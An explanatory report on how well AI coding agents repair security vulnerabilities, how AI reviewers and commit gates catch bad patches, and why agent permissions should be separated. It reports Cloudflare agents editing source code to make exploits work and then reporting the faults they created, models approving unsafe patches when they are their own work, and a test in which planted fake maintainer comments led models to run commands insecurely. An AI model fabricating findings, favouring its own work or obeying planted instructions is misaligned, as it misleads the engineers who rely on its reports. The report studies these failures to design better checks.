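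Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check, so judging patches by the PoC alone inflated the success rate 1.83 times. Relying on PoC results could also easily lead a company to choose the worse repair agent, since GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but repaired slightly fewer vulnerabilities.

Raising the budget from $5 to $25 a task hardly helped. Codex's score rose from 59.2% to 61.5% and stopped improving at $15. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. This suggests that the agents mostly weren't running out of budget on repairs they had understood.

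Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 were incomplete guards near the crash, like the one in mruby. New memory faults were rare, and on average 95.7% of patches passed the sanitizer check on harmless inputs. Only 75.5% passed the output comparison, and 79.9% passed the unit tests. A team that adds only a sanitizer run to the PoC has therefore probably added the check that catches the fewest bad patches.

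When Shen and colleagues dropped the output comparison and kept everything else, the agents' success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. They examined all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and found that every one was a bad fix, not a good patch rejected over a trivial difference.

Even the full set of checks lets some bad patches through. On manual review, 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed still left part of the root cause in place. They passed because the fuzzers had not found an input that exposed the remaining fault. Excluding these patches would lower Codex's success rate from 59.2% to about 55%.

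PatchBench leaves out the easier vulnerabilities, where the program crashes at the faulty line and a check there is the right repair, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as the failure rate of AI patches in general. The distance between the cause and the crash varies between projects, and nobody seems to have measured it for the reports that agents now handle every day.

These layers are also hard to use outside a benchmark, because a team that still needs a fix has no correctly repaired program to compare outputs with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on harmless inputs. That would catch the deleted feature in nDPI. In mruby it could mislead, because the old program already gave wrong answers to some harmless inputs, and a correct patch would change them. Someone who knows what the program is for would then have to decide which differences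 are improvements.

The other layers need no reference patch. A project that already uses fuzzing can generate variants of a PoC in minutes and run its own tests on the result. This works whether or not the agent that wrote the patch also found the fault, as long as that agent doesn't choose the inputs.

### Patches that pass every automated check

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) examines patches that pass automated checks. Early in 2026, the Georgia Tech team, which built Atlantis for the AIxCC contest, gave 63 crashes from the contest's final to ten combinations of coding agent and model. Every patch had to compile, pass the project's existing tests and stop the crash. If a patch failed, the agent saw the error and tried again, up to three attempts in all. Retrying gives a patch that merely suppresses the crash more chances to pass.

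The team then read all 630 resulting patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them. It found that 145 were semantically incorrect, meaning they passed every automated check but were still wrong. The counts in the table add up to 155 because some patches were wrong in more than one way.

| Problem with the patch | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check for missing data, plus an early exit that skipped later processing |
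| It treated the symptom | 38 | A larger buffer where the length calculation was wrong |
| Its guard was too weak or incomplete | 28 | A size limit that still allowed huge memory allocations |
| It used the wrong function or data type | 15 | Reliance on a packet length that the attacker controls |
| It took the wrong security approach | 15 | A list of permitted protocols for a lookup feature that should have been disabled |
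| Reviewers disagreed about it | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect repair |

The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities. About 20% of their passing patches, roughly 11 of 56, were wrong. For the weakest combination, about 40% were wrong.

These automated checks closely resemble the ones Google lists for CodeMender's patches to OSS-Fuzz crashes. CodeMender is a different agent and may well do better. But if its error rate is anywhere near 20%, its patches need the review that Google engineers give them during the beta, and the maintainers will have to take over that review when the beta ends.

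Existing tests miss so much partly because they were written before the vulnerability was found. They cover behaviour that somebody thought to check, and a new vulnerability is usually in behaviour that nobody did. Maintainers tend to write the test that shows whether it is fixed together with the fix itself. Researchers at Northwestern University collected such tests for 112 security bugs in 84 projects and ran AI patches against them. According to Pogorelec, patches from the newest model they tried, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time and passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time. The benchmark also failed at least one correct patch because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so a failure does not always mean the fix is bad.

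An agent repairing a new vulnerability has no such test to run, so somebody has to write one. A tester who works from the original crash and the program's documentation, without seeing the patch, can still share the fixer's misunderstanding, but only by reaching it independently.

Team Atlanta also tried generating several patches for one vulnerability and having a model choose among those that passed the tests. On vulnerabilities where at least one passing patch was wrong, this almost always produced a higher share of correct patches than any single agent did. Three candidates gave the best average result, and more added cost without reliably helping. The approach needs at least one correct candidate, so it would not have helped with the 67 PatchBench tasks that no agent solved.

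Agents are improving quickly. An early Google system repaired 15% of the fuzzer crashes in Google's own dataset, according to Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025). On Team Atlanta's 63 crashes, Claude Code with a 2025 model correctly repaired 33, and a year later the best combinations of agent and model correctly repaired about 45. The share of passing patches that were wrong fell from about 38% to about 20%. AI companies have since released stronger models than any of these studies tested, so current error rates are probably lower. But as wrong patches become rarer, reviewers may trust passing tests more and read each patch less carefully.

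### The argument over 1Password's figures

The most widely quoted figures on bad AI patches come from a paper that Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password published in August 2026. They chose six recent vulnerabilities whose official fixes had to change several files, functions or code paths. One was "Copy Fail", which let an ordinary user of a Linux machine gain full control of it. Two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made 6,480 attempts between them under varied conditions. Some prompts contained correct information about the fault and some contained errors. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

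1Password's own summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the results for the other 6,080. Of these, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both.

More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often patched this by neutralising selected characters in the input, but an attacker may find a dangerous input that avoids those characters. A sound repair would replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

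The study's grading was flawed because the two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Each patch got one grade from a fresh session of the model that wrote it and one from the other model, and the researchers averaged the two. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a furious attack on the study, cites the paper's own finding that the automated grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time.

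The graders also used the official fixes as their standard, but the first official fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a count that is wrong by one), which the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. According to flyingpenguin, 248 AI patches reproduced that error, and the graders noticed it in 24 of them. In Chrome, many patches moved the vulnerability to another part of the program, and the graders still scored many of these as clean. Both grading mistakes made the models look better than they were, so correcting them would lower the 26%.

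Trail of Bits objected in September that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching". Wheeler summarises the firm's complaints in *Do not presume AI can correctly fix all vulnerabilities*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. According to the firm, some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, others prohibited testing, and the models ran at default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit supplied with the task. It conceded that this figure far overstates the rate of repair, because a patch can block an exploit without fully fixing the vulnerability.

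The two sides differ more in tone than in substance. A patch can block the exploit and still be bad, and PatchBench found the same with better methods. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, whose patches the 1Password paper criticised, and 1Password was using the paper to launch a research team. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the 1Password paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier academic work, including Meta's benchmark.

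1Password updated its summary on 26 October. It kept the percentages, clarified that they include prompts of mixed accuracy, and acknowledged criticism that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce. It also passed on Anthropic's recommendation that teams verify patches by running code instead of only inspecting it, and keep experts as the final reviewers.

The 26% comes from hard vulnerabilities, with partly bad instructions and unreliable grading, so it is not a good estimate of how often an agent's patch will be wrong in ordinary use. Team Atlanta's study is better for that purpose because its vulnerabilities were more varied and people graded every patch.

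### How often people get fixes wrong

These AI figures mean little without a human comparison. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin and colleagues sampled fixes for faults found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. Fixes for concurrency faults, which depend on the timing of several tasks running at once, were wrong 39% of the time.

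Comparing this rate with Team Atlanta's 20% does not show that agents have caught up with human developers, because the two rates measure different things. Yin and colleagues studied fixes that developers had released, usually after a colleague's review, and could count only errors that somebody later noticed. Team Atlanta's patches had passed only automated checks, and its reviewers went looking for errors. Human first drafts would presumably be wrong more often than released fixes, and a search as thorough as Team Atlanta's would find more errors in the released fixes too.

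One direct comparison, the 2025 paper *Are LLM Patches Secure*, examined patches for more than 20,000 GitHub issues. A language model working without tools introduced 185 new vulnerabilities, while the developers who had handled the same issues introduced 20. Both rates are below 1%, and the model is now old. The researchers also tested agents on a smaller set of issues, and the agents with the most autonomy introduced the most vulnerabilities.

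People also do badly on hard security fixes. Besides the kernel's off-by-one error, flyingpenguin mentions freenginx, a web server whose maintainers rejected a patch from Trail of Bits and wrote one that let a client crash the server. PHP's October fix was incomplete. Shen and colleagues discarded some candidate tasks because the developers' official security fix did not address the root cause.

Expert reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a change is acceptable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers re-reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them.

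No trial has yet had experienced maintainers and current agents repair the same unseen vulnerabilities, with the same strict reviewers grading both without knowing who wrote each fix. Until there is one, the evidence supports checking everyone's security fixes more thoroughly than most projects do, but not holding agents to a standard of perfection that people have never met.

### What a bad handover costs

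If one agent finds a fault and another repairs it, the fixer depends on the information the finder passes on. In the 1Password study, the researchers deliberately varied the information in the prompts. They report that 31% of patches were clean when the prompts gave carefully vetted information about the fault and the right direction for a fix, but only 15% were clean when the prompts were wrong about the cause or the fix.

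flyingpenguin quotes a much bigger gap from the August paper, 65.0% against 15.2%. The two sources agree about the effect of wrong guidance and differ about the effect of right guidance, possibly because they count different prompts or different kinds of success. Unreliable grading affects all of these numbers. The direction is probably safe, since even on the smaller figures a wrong diagnosis halves the success rate.

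This is a real drawback of separation, but its size depends on how often the finder is wrong. Using the smaller gap of 16 percentage points, the average rate of clean patches falls from 31% to about 29.4% if one report in ten has a wrong diagnosis, and to 23% if half of them do. The prompts in the study were wrong on purpose, so they don't indicate which case is more realistic.

A combined agent can also misdiagnose a fault and act on wrong information, and no one has had a chance to check the diagnosis before the repair. But it keeps everything it learned during the diagnosis, such as the code paths it followed and the explanations it ruled out. A short report leaves out most of this. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the wrong fixes in their study came from developers who had never before worked on the files involved.

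Some of the missing information is basic, such as how to build and test the program. According to Pogorelec, giving the agent these instructions in the Northwestern study raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points. A finder that has reproduced a crash already has the build commands, and including them in the report takes almost no effort.

The finder's diagnosis needs more care, because a fixer may follow a confident mistake. A good handover would include the crashing input, the full crash log, the exact version of the code and the explanations the finder tested and rejected. It would mark the suspected cause as unconfirmed and give the evidence for it. In mruby, a report with the diagnosis "missing type check in the VM" would have sent the fixer to the wrong file. A report that gave the crash, the number of arguments and the open question of why the VM found an unpacked value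 there would have pointed towards the compiler.

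## Which kind of second reviewer catches a bad fix

A wrong patch can pass its tests, so a team may want a second AI reviewer to read it before a person does. That reviewer can be the same model in a fresh conversation or a different model, and it can read either the fixer's evidence or evidence from another source. In experiments so far, the choice of evidence has made a bigger difference than the choice of model, though the best experiment on evidence used small models and did not involve patches.

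### A fresh conversation

An engineer who asks a coding agent whether its patch is ready to merge usually asks in the conversation where the agent wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the answer by changing where the work under review appeared for ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the neutral version, the work appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In another, it appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the last, the model did the work and rated it in a single reply.

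One of their experiments used SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that check whether a patch works. They picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, had the models write patches, and asked how correct each patch was on a ten-point scale.

A good reviewer rates working patches above broken ones. This is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

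In a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, which means the reviewer ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89, or about 11 wrong pairs in 100, when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. These figures come from an experiment with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and aren't an average over all ten models. Every model showed the bias in at least one kind of task, but not in every kind.

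The models raised their ratings of broken patches more than their ratings of working ones, which makes bad fixes harder to catch. In another test, the researchers hid fake maintainer comments in the code that told the model to do something unsafe, such as running commands insecurely. They then asked whether to approve only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the unsafe patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

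Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. When the researchers added "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this" to the neutral version, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. Hiding the author's name therefore achieves little if the reviewer can still see the conversation. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either.

The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when a model rated another model's code in the same position. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of other people's patches before using it could therefore measure 0.99, then get 0.89 when the agent reviews its own patches.

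Khullar and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed the project's tests, so the 0.99 measures how well a model predicts test failures, which a team can discover by running the tests. A patch that passed the tests but was still wrong, as a security fix can be, would have counted as correct. A fresh conversation may help a model catch such patches too, but this experiment didn't test that.

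In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found a much smaller benefit. Song asked reviewers to list the errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that were planted) with recall (the share of planted errors that were reported). Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh one. A gain of 1.5 points on 30 items could easily be chance.

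The two results conflict less than they seem to. Khullar and colleagues asked for an overall rating, where a lenient reviewer can give a higher number, while Song asked for specific errors. The origin of the errors probably matters more. In Song's study, Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, so a reviewer continuing the conversation that produced a module was not judging its own mistakes. The broken patches in Khullar's study did contain the model's own mistakes, and the bias mostly disappeared when the mistakes were someone else's.

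Song's fresh session also did not see the original request, which could have offset some of the benefit. But the missing request doesn't obviously explain the small gain, because in another condition a new Claude session, running as a sub-agent, was given the request and scored only 23.8%.

The large effect on a model's judgement of its own mistakes is reason enough to use a fresh conversation. On Song's figures, a second review in the original conversation was counterproductive, scoring 21.7%, significantly below the fresh session.

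### Why two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of bad patches and a team adds a second reviewer with the same record. If their misses were independent, both would miss 16% of bad patches (0.4 × 0.4). The real figure is usually higher because reviewers tend to miss the same patches, a pattern that researchers explained while studying aircraft-style redundancy in software.

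In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program and the system takes the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, explains that these programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others and separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) describes how later researchers applied this idea to methods of finding faults, which is the application relevant to choosing a second reviewer.

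Let θ be the chance that a certain kind of reviewer misses a particular bad patch. If two reviewers of that kind read the patch without seeing each other's comments, both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all bad patches, this gives:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average chance of a miss, and its square is the chance that both reviewers miss if their misses are independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much the difficulty differs from one patch to another. It is never negative, so two reviewers of the same kind can't do better than independence on average. They match it only if every bad patch is equally hard to catch.

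Suppose half the bad patches are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer has a 0.1 chance of missing an obvious one and a 0.7 chance of missing a subtle one. Both reviewers miss 0.01 of the obvious half and 0.49 of the subtle half, or 0.25 of all bad patches. If their misses were independent across all patches, the average miss rate of 0.4 would give only 0.16. The 0.09 difference is the variance in the chance of a miss across patches. Nearly all the patches that get past both reviewers are subtle.

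Adding more reviewers of the same kind widens the gap between the prediction and the truth:

| Reviewers of the same kind | All miss, if independent | All miss, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.4% |

The example is also optimistic, because each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching even a subtle bad patch. If the model always approves a bad patch, θ is 1 and no number of reviewers will catch it.

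Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods, as *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) notes. With two kinds of reviewer, A and B, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if A and B tend to miss the same patches, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose B has the opposite weaknesses from A, so that it misses the patches A finds obvious with probability 0.7 and the ones A finds subtle with probability 0.1. In each half, the probability that both miss a patch is then 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Each reviewer alone still misses 40% of the patches, but both miss only 7%, compared with 16% if their misses were independent.

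So picking the second reviewer by its own score isn't enough, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a reviewer with opposite weaknesses exists. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of diversity in programs that 14 language models wrote for three old contest problems. Pairing programs improved reliability, especially when they came from different sources, but correlated failures remained, and the gain depended on the programming language and on how the researchers generated the programs.

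### A different model

Models from different companies have many of the same weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

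The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met would also tend to choose those. But a team choosing a reviewer has the same problem whether the models agree because of their training or because the mistake is a natural one.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Using a reviewer from a different supplier may therefore help less with today's strong models than it did with older ones, though results on exam questions may not carry over exactly to patches.

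The researchers also had some models grade others. A grader accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A weak reviewer can likewise block a strong fixer's good patches.

Song tested mixed pairs of reviewers. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

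But some of it came from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, while three runs of fresh reviews by Claude found 56, 37 and 29. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair's 82. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model from Google, had an F1 score of 24.0%, lower than Claude's score when it reviewed its own work in the original conversation.

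Putting Song's counts into the formula shows that even the mixed pair's misses were not independent. Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses were independent, both models would have missed 35.9% of the errors. Both actually missed 65 errors, or 43.3%, so the covariance was positive, at about 7 percentage points. Each model caught some errors that the other missed, but they missed the same errors more often than chance would predict.

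On the code modules, Claude in a fresh session had the best F1 score, 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors but raised more false alarms. GPT-5.4's clearest lead was on the tutorials. The code results are more relevant than the overall figure to a team that reviews patches, although these smaller comparisons are also less certain.

A different model also has its own knowledge gaps. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other companies' models to such gaps, where the reviewer usually claimed that some tool or feature did not exist. The classification relied on keywords that nobody checked by hand. A reviewer with older training data could reject a sound fix because the fix calls a function missing from that data.

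The data has worse problems. Song threw out one run of Claude reviewing its own work because 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The remaining Claude records have no raw output to check them against. The material was in Korean, and the program that matched reported errors to planted ones compared keywords. In one run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some correct findings, which would exaggerate the benefit of the mixed pair.

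*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how easily a small study of second reviews can mislead. Kwon's review system found a planted defect in 22 of 24 runs with two passes and in 14 of 24 with one. The difference looks significant if the runs are treated as 24 separate trials (p = 0.017), but they were eight cases repeated three times, and repeats of a case usually came out the same. When compared by case, two passes did better on five and equally well on the other three, which gives p = 0.0625. Kwon dropped the claim. Within the two-pass runs, the second pass never lost a defect that the first had found, but all of its gains came from a single case.

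A different model is probably worth using as a reviewer if it is about as capable as the fixer. Some of the gain in Song's study is likely real, because even strong models missed partly different errors. But it would be a mistake to report the product of two models' error rates as the risk.

### Different evidence

A second model can't correct a mistake in the data if it reads the same data. Suppose two reviewers check whether a manager has approved a database change, and both read a cached record from before the manager withdrew the approval. Both will report that the change is approved, even if they were trained differently. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together.

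In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the evidence. Their simulated agents proposed actions such as restarting jobs, changing access rights and deleting files. Each action was safe only if certain conditions held. A commit gate, the control between a proposed action and the live system, let the action through only if two checks both approved it.

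In every arrangement, Qwen3-4B did the first check, reading the system's state through an interface that drew on the same underlying data as the agent's own. The second check used either Qwen3-4B again or Phi-4-mini. This second reviewer read either the shared data or a separately maintained copy, which could also be out of date, but for different reasons. Every arrangement used two model calls, so none had an advantage from extra checking.

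The researchers built 2,880 scenarios from 48 kinds of task, with various faults in the data, and held some tasks back for the final test. The table shows how often both checks approved an unsafe action in that test.

| Second check | All faults together | Shared data out of date | Every source out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 91.5% | 87.4% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
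| Same model, separate source | 33.3% | 9.8% | 80.5% |
| Different model, separate source | 22.9% | 7.3% | 41.4% |

Changing the reviewer's data source cut unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 points for changing its model. The source mattered most when the shared data was out of date and the separate copy was usually current. In that case, a different model reading the shared data approved 81.7% of the unsafe actions, while the original model with one look at the separate copy approved 9.8%.

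A separate source helped even with fewer checks. Across all test scenarios, safe and unsafe, a vote by two models on the shared data let through an unsafe action 27.8% of the time. A single check by Qwen on the separate copy did so 16.5% of the time. Asking Qwen three times about the shared data and taking the majority was no better than asking once.

Reviewers that make independent errors are still of limited use if they all read the same wrong record. To test whether the second model helped little because Qwen and Phi were too alike, Zheng and colleagues replaced the language models with simple programs whose errors were independent by design. Two of these programs still approved 65.9% of unsafe actions when they shared a source, and 22.8% when they did not.

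A separate source fails when it has the same fault as the first. When every source was out of date, the same model with a separate source approved 80.5% of unsafe actions, hardly fewer than with the shared one. Using a different model as well lowered this to 41.4%, the best result. A different model can therefore help when every source is bad, but a reviewer that approves two in five unsafe actions shouldn't run without human oversight.

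The reviewers in this experiment were very small by current standards, each with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Qwen's AUROC was 0.555 on the shared data, close to chance, and 0.666 on the separate copy. Phi-4-mini rejected 62.8% of the safe actions even with the separate copy, so some of the benefit of adding it came from its tendency to reject most actions, safe or not. A frontier model would judge good evidence far better and might detect from a timestamp that a record was old, but it still couldn't detect that an approval had been withdrawn if the withdrawal was missing from its data.

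The result also did not hold on another task. The researchers tested 240 questions about financial documents, with deliberately corrupted tables as the shared evidence and the correct tables as the separate source. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted tables and 20% when it read the correct ones, so better evidence did not help. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a separate source helps only if the reviewer is good enough to use it.

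Giving better evidence to the agent that proposed the action was not enough either, and the gate still had to be able to stop the agent. In one test, agents that had proposed something unsafe got one chance to reconsider. They repeated an unsafe proposal 92.2% of the time after reading the shared data again and 69.8% of the time after reading the separate copy.

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action happens. The researchers built a small live system with a real database and, in 36 runs, had another program change the data between the last check and the action. Every arrangement that relied only on reviewers let the same 12 unsafe actions through, because all the reviewers' evidence came from before the change.

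They then moved the check into the database operation that carried out the action, so nothing could happen between the two. A rule covering only some of the conditions still let nine unsafe actions through in those 36 runs, all involving conditions it did not cover. A rule covering every condition let none through in all 216 runs of the live experiment, and completed 81% of the tasks safely. When someone can write down every condition in advance, this kind of check is better than any AI reviewer. The experiment forced the change to happen at the worst moment, so it doesn't show how often this occurs in practice.

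Often nobody can write down every condition, or the database can't check them all. For those cases, the researchers built a controller that chose among the available checks using signs such as the age of the data. At the same cost as the two-model vote on shared data, it cut unsafe actions from 27.8% to 12.7% and completed more tasks. But in tests with two kinds of fault absent from its training, a version designed to keep unsafe actions below 5% allowed 16% with one and 26% with the other.

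A clean build is the closest thing a patch reviewer has to a separate source. Suppose the fixer compiled the program with a debugging option that happens to hide the fault, then saved a log showing that the PoC no longer crashes the program. Two models reading that log would probably both accept the patch. A reviewer that builds the patched code from scratch with normal settings and runs the PoC would see the crash.

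Patches have the same timing problem. A reviewer may approve a patch on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague may merge a change that opens another route to the faulty code. The remedy, similar to the database rule, is to rerun the tests on the exact code about to be merged and to cancel the approval if that code has changed since the review. This catches only what the tests cover, whereas the database rule could cover every condition.

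### What splitting the roles has achieved

Some teams, including Cloudflare, already combine several of these kinds of separation. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system in which one model looks for vulnerabilities and a different model triages the results and prepares the fixes. An agent that reports a vulnerability must say who the attacker would be and supply a proof of concept and a draft patch. Another agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding.

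The proof-of-concept exploit has to run on the original code. Cloudflare made this a rule because its agents sometimes edited the source to make their exploit work, then reported the fault they had created. A second model that read only the edited code and the successful exploit could easily have accepted the report. Testing on untouched code prevents this error whichever model does the reviewing.

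By June, about 12,057 of 20,799 raw candidates had survived validation. Cloudflare's breakdown of the other candidates includes duplicates and findings that someone needed to reproduce, so the validating agent did not reject all of them. The second model was used only after validation, on a pool that also included another scanner's findings. It merged 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings as low-risk or filed against the wrong code, leaving 7,245 for engineers.

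This saved the engineers a lot of reading, but it doesn't show how much the second model improved accuracy. Cloudflare did not run the same system with one model for comparison, and it doesn't say how many real vulnerabilities its system misses. It reports that the share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare credits better background information for the agents, but a validator that had become too lenient would have produced the same fall.

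Liu and Xie's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Agentic AI Framework for Web Vulnerability Detection, Mitigation and Patching* (2026), compares one agent that did everything with a staged system that had separate agents for analysis, repair and verification. Both were given the same 230 known vulnerabilities, and all the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The single agent repaired 73 and the staged system repaired 78, at 51% higher cost.

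That difference is only weak evidence that the staged system is better. Both systems repaired the same 66 vulnerabilities, the staged system alone repaired 12 more, and the single agent alone repaired 7 more. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would happen by chance about a third of the time if the two systems were equally good.

Before the verifier acted, 76 of the patches were good and 154 were bad, according to hidden tests. The verifier objected to 7 of the good patches and 39 of the bad ones, so it missed about three-quarters of the bad ones. Its acceptance was weak evidence that a patch was good, because it lowered the chance that the patch was bad only from 67% to 62.5%.

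When the verifier objected to a patch, the repairing agent got one more try. The second try fixed 3 of the 39 bad patches and broke 1 of the good ones. One of the three fixes was to a file path check that an attacker could evade by writing a slash as "%2f". The verifier noticed this, and the agent changed the patch to decode such characters before checking the path. Catching a bad fix therefore rarely led to a good one, although a person could still have used the objections to decide where to look.

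Having the repairing agent check its own patch more thoroughly, instead of using a verifier, did not help. The agent repaired 73 vulnerabilities with the extra check, and 76 with neither the extra check nor the verifier. Some of the bad patches the verifier seemed to miss may have been reasonable, because the hidden tests sometimes accepted only one particular solution. In one case, the tests required the program to discard part of a request and failed a patch that added a permission check instead. Even so, a verifier that ran on the same model as the repairing agent and mostly read code was a weak safeguard.

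*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from separation on the same 230 vulnerabilities. In this system, some agents investigate the fault and write a program that reproduces it, and another agent reruns that program before accepting the diagnosis. The patch reviewer sees the agreed diagnosis, the code change and the test results, but not the fixer's reasoning. The diagnosis reviewer is also told that agreement among agents is not evidence.

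With the model GLM-5.2, the full system repaired 73.0% of the vulnerabilities, and a single agent doing the whole job repaired 60.9%. The repair rate was 69.1% with a single agent for just the diagnosis, and 67.8% with a single agent for writing and reviewing the patch. No test removed only the reviewer, so the gain could also come from giving each agent a smaller task. The extra agents also made the system slower and more expensive.

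This system may have gained more than the Chalmers one because its reviewers had more evidence than the code and someone else's account of it. They could rerun the attack, and they had test results for inputs that the patch should block and inputs that it should still accept. That would fit what Zheng and colleagues found about evidence. But the two systems also used different models and allowed different numbers of retries, so the comparison can't show whether the extra evidence caused the larger gain. EviRepair also generated its own tests, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the tests and the patch.

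The benefit may also shrink as models improve. On these vulnerabilities, EviRepair beat the better of two ordinary coding agents by 8.3 percentage points with Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest model tested, and by 5.7 points with GLM-5.2. With DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, which did best overall, the lead was 1.3 points, or three more repairs out of 230. On a second benchmark, though, the lead with DeepSeek was 6.3 points, so the extra agents can still help a stronger model.

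## Separate permissions for reading and changing systems

A reviewer can stop a bad fix only if the agent that wrote it can't install it without approval. An agent's credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens it presents to other systems) determine what it can install. If an agent sends a database a command with a valid administrator token, the database will usually carry out the command, regardless of the role assigned in the agent's instructions.

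Suppose a team prompts one agent to find faults, another to repair them and a third to deploy the repairs, but gives all three the same administrator token. If the first agent misunderstands its job, it can change the live system as easily as the third can. The access log shows one account for all three, so it doesn't identify which agent made a change, and cancelling the token stops all of them. Microsoft guidance from July 2026 lists shared secrets and reliance on prompts among the common mistakes in setting up agents.

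The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries wrote together, gives a similar example. A company gives an agent write access across the file systems of its devices so that it can install patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. An instruction in the prompt not to delete logs might have prevented the deletion, but an account without permission to delete logs would have prevented it however the insider phrased the request.

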